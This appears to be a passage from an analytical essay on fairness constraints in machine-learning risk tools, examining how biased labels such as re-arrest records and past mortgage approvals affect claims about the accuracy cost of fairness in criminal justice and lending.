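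They also flipped labels in two standard datasets, on income and on German credit. Constrained models were sometimes more accurate on the correct labels than unconstrained ones, because the constraint kept the model from fitting the flipped labels too closely. When they flipped the labels of people over 30 who were bad credit risks in the German data, one constraint still worked, although the theory predicts it would fail. There were few such people, and the model already accepted nearly all the good risks.

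The theory assumes that errors don't depend on a person's score and that the inputs are accurate. When Liao and Naghizadeh let the scores understate one group's merits, none of the constraints held in general. Past arrests and old delinquencies are inputs with this kind of problem.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to such constraints even when the labels are right. If two groups have different distributions of risk, perfectly accurate risk estimates will still produce different error rates. Removing the difference means treating some low-risk people in one group as high risk, or some high-risk people in another as low risk. Leaving out group membership can also be unfair. Women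 are less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime, so a tool that ignores sex can overstate their risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests are a biased label, especially for minor drug offences, but they see no easy solution and don't think parity constraints generally provide one.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

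Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are more optimistic about fairness constraints. They argue that re-arrest data are racially biased, so a model that gets worse at predicting re-arrest could even be better at predicting crime. This is their reply to critics who warn that a fairer risk tool releases more future offenders. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) had already pointed out that "accuracy" usually means agreement with the known labels, and that researchers studying the trade-off had given this little attention.

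A loss of accuracy in predicting re-arrest doesn't prove a loss of public safety, but a fairness constraint may still reduce safety. The constraint helps only if it moves predictions towards the true outcome, and identical arrest data can come from different patterns of offending. Suppose police re-arrest 400 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. If they catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, 500 people reoffended in each, and flagging equal shares makes sense. If they catch 80% in both, 500 people reoffended in the first group and 375 in the second. If they catch 60% in the first and 80% in the second, the numbers are about 667 and 375, and flagging equal shares moves the predictions away from the truth.

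Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They think the correction doesn't reduce safety as long as it is no bigger than the bias in arrests. To indicate the size of that bias, they estimate that black people's COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. But this gap in scores doesn't measure how often police arrest people for the same conduct. They say the comparison controls for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no count of past arrests or convictions.

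Their own experiment is also a weak test. They trained models to reproduce COMPAS's high and low scores, so their finding that a model widened the racial gap in its training data is about imitating COMPAS, not predicting arrests. They then checked the models against re-arrest records for 1,244 people. The paper defines a "positive" as a high-risk rating in one place and a low-risk rating in another. Its counts fit only the second definition, because 42% of the black people and 29% of the others are "negatives", which is close to the re-arrest rates in the corrected ProPublica file.

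Read that way, the model with an equal share flagged rated about 98% of both groups low risk. It met the constraint by flagging hardly anyone. A model built to equalise error rates changed the ratings less drastically. The table gives the net number of people whom each constraint moved from high to low risk:

| Constraint | Moved to low risk | Of these, later re-arrested | Not re-arrested | False arrests needed to break even |
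|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share flagged | 277 | 190 | 87 | 52 |
| Equal error rates | 212 | 110 | 102 | 4 |

The last column is the number of re-arrested people who would have to be innocent for the constrained model to classify as many people correctly as the unconstrained one. With equal shares flagged, more than a quarter of the 190 re-arrested people would have to be innocent. Each hidden reoffender among the 87 would raise the required number by one. It is hard to believe that so many were innocent, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai offer no evidence that they were.

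The equal-error-rates model supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai much better. Measured against re-arrest, it misclassified only eight more people out of 1,244, so it lost little accuracy even by the critics' own standard. They also cite work by Emily Black and others, who argue that almost any prediction problem has several equally accurate models, some with smaller group differences. This argument doesn't depend on label error, so it is a safer basis for their conclusion. However, the constraint didn't equalise the error rates on re-arrest. Among people without a new arrest, the model rated 7.5% of black people and 2.7% of the others high risk, down from 27% and 10% before.

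### Mortgage approvals are not defaults

To show that the argument applies to lending, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a 2023 mortgage study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai. In that study, a fairness constraint raised the model's approvals of black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by nearly 15 points for black applicants. False positives rose by 362%, which Zou and Khern-am-nuai treat as a possible burden on lenders.

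The data were disclosed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a US law that requires lenders to report information about loan applications. The outcome is whether the lender approved the loan, and the study has no data on repayment. Accuracy therefore measures how often the model agrees with lenders' past decisions. A false positive is an applicant the model accepted but a lender had rejected, and who might have repaid the loan.

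Cofone and Khern-am-nuai at one point describe the outcome as similarity to people who had paid off loans, which doesn't match the data. The study is evidence about bias in lenders' decisions. It can't show whether a constraint makes predictions of default better or worse, or what the extra approvals would cost.

### Is prediction itself the problem?

Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that most of these remedies do not address the main source of inequality. She considers three responses to racial disparity in risk assessment: excluding inputs linked to race, adjusting the algorithm to equalise its predictions, and abandoning algorithms. She calls them superficial at best and possibly counterproductive. All prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society, predictions by judges and computers alike will carry past inequality forward.

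This objection would apply even if the label were perfect and the court had a complete record of every offence. If poverty and poor schooling had led one group to offend more, an accurate tool would rate more of its members high risk, and detention could make their prospects worse. Correcting the label would only prevent police habits from raising their risk ratings further.

Mayson wants lawmakers to define more clearly which risks matter. She argues that a risk can't justify coercion if nobody can measure it without racial distortion. Where measurement is reliable, she wants courts to respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. Label errors would still do harm, but of a different kind. If a high score brought help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive would be less serious. But a group whose reoffenders often escaped arrest would look safer than it was and get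 too little help, as Black patients did in the health care example.

### When the record is what matters

Some institutions have good reason to predict the record itself. A county planning its jail needs to forecast arrests, including wrongful ones, because everyone the police bring in may need a bed. For that purpose, re-arrest is the right outcome to predict, and people who reoffend without being arrested are irrelevant. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of re-arrest.

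The reply is much weaker when a court uses the forecast to detain someone. Two defendants might each have a 50% chance of reoffending, but the police are more active where the first one lives. If they reoffend, the first has an 80% chance of being caught and the second has a 50% chance, so their chances of re-arrest are 40% and 25%. A judge who detains everyone above 30% would jail the first and free the second, although they are equally likely to reoffend. The judge would need a reason other than public safety to jail people for living where the police are more active.

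Lenders are in a better position, because a bank has a legitimate interest in losses on its own loans and keeps its own records of them. A customer's unreported default on a payday loan may help predict those losses, but it isn't one of them. This reasoning applies less well when the label is any 90-day delinquency in a credit bureau's file. That label includes debts to other lenders and sometimes other people's debts, and a bank has no interest in predicting whether someone else's loan will appear in its customer's file.

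The choice of label can also matter in court. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain that US law can treat a lending policy as discriminatory if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally, unless the lender has a valid business need for it. A lender would find it easier to defend a model of losses on its own loans than a model of what the bureau recorded.
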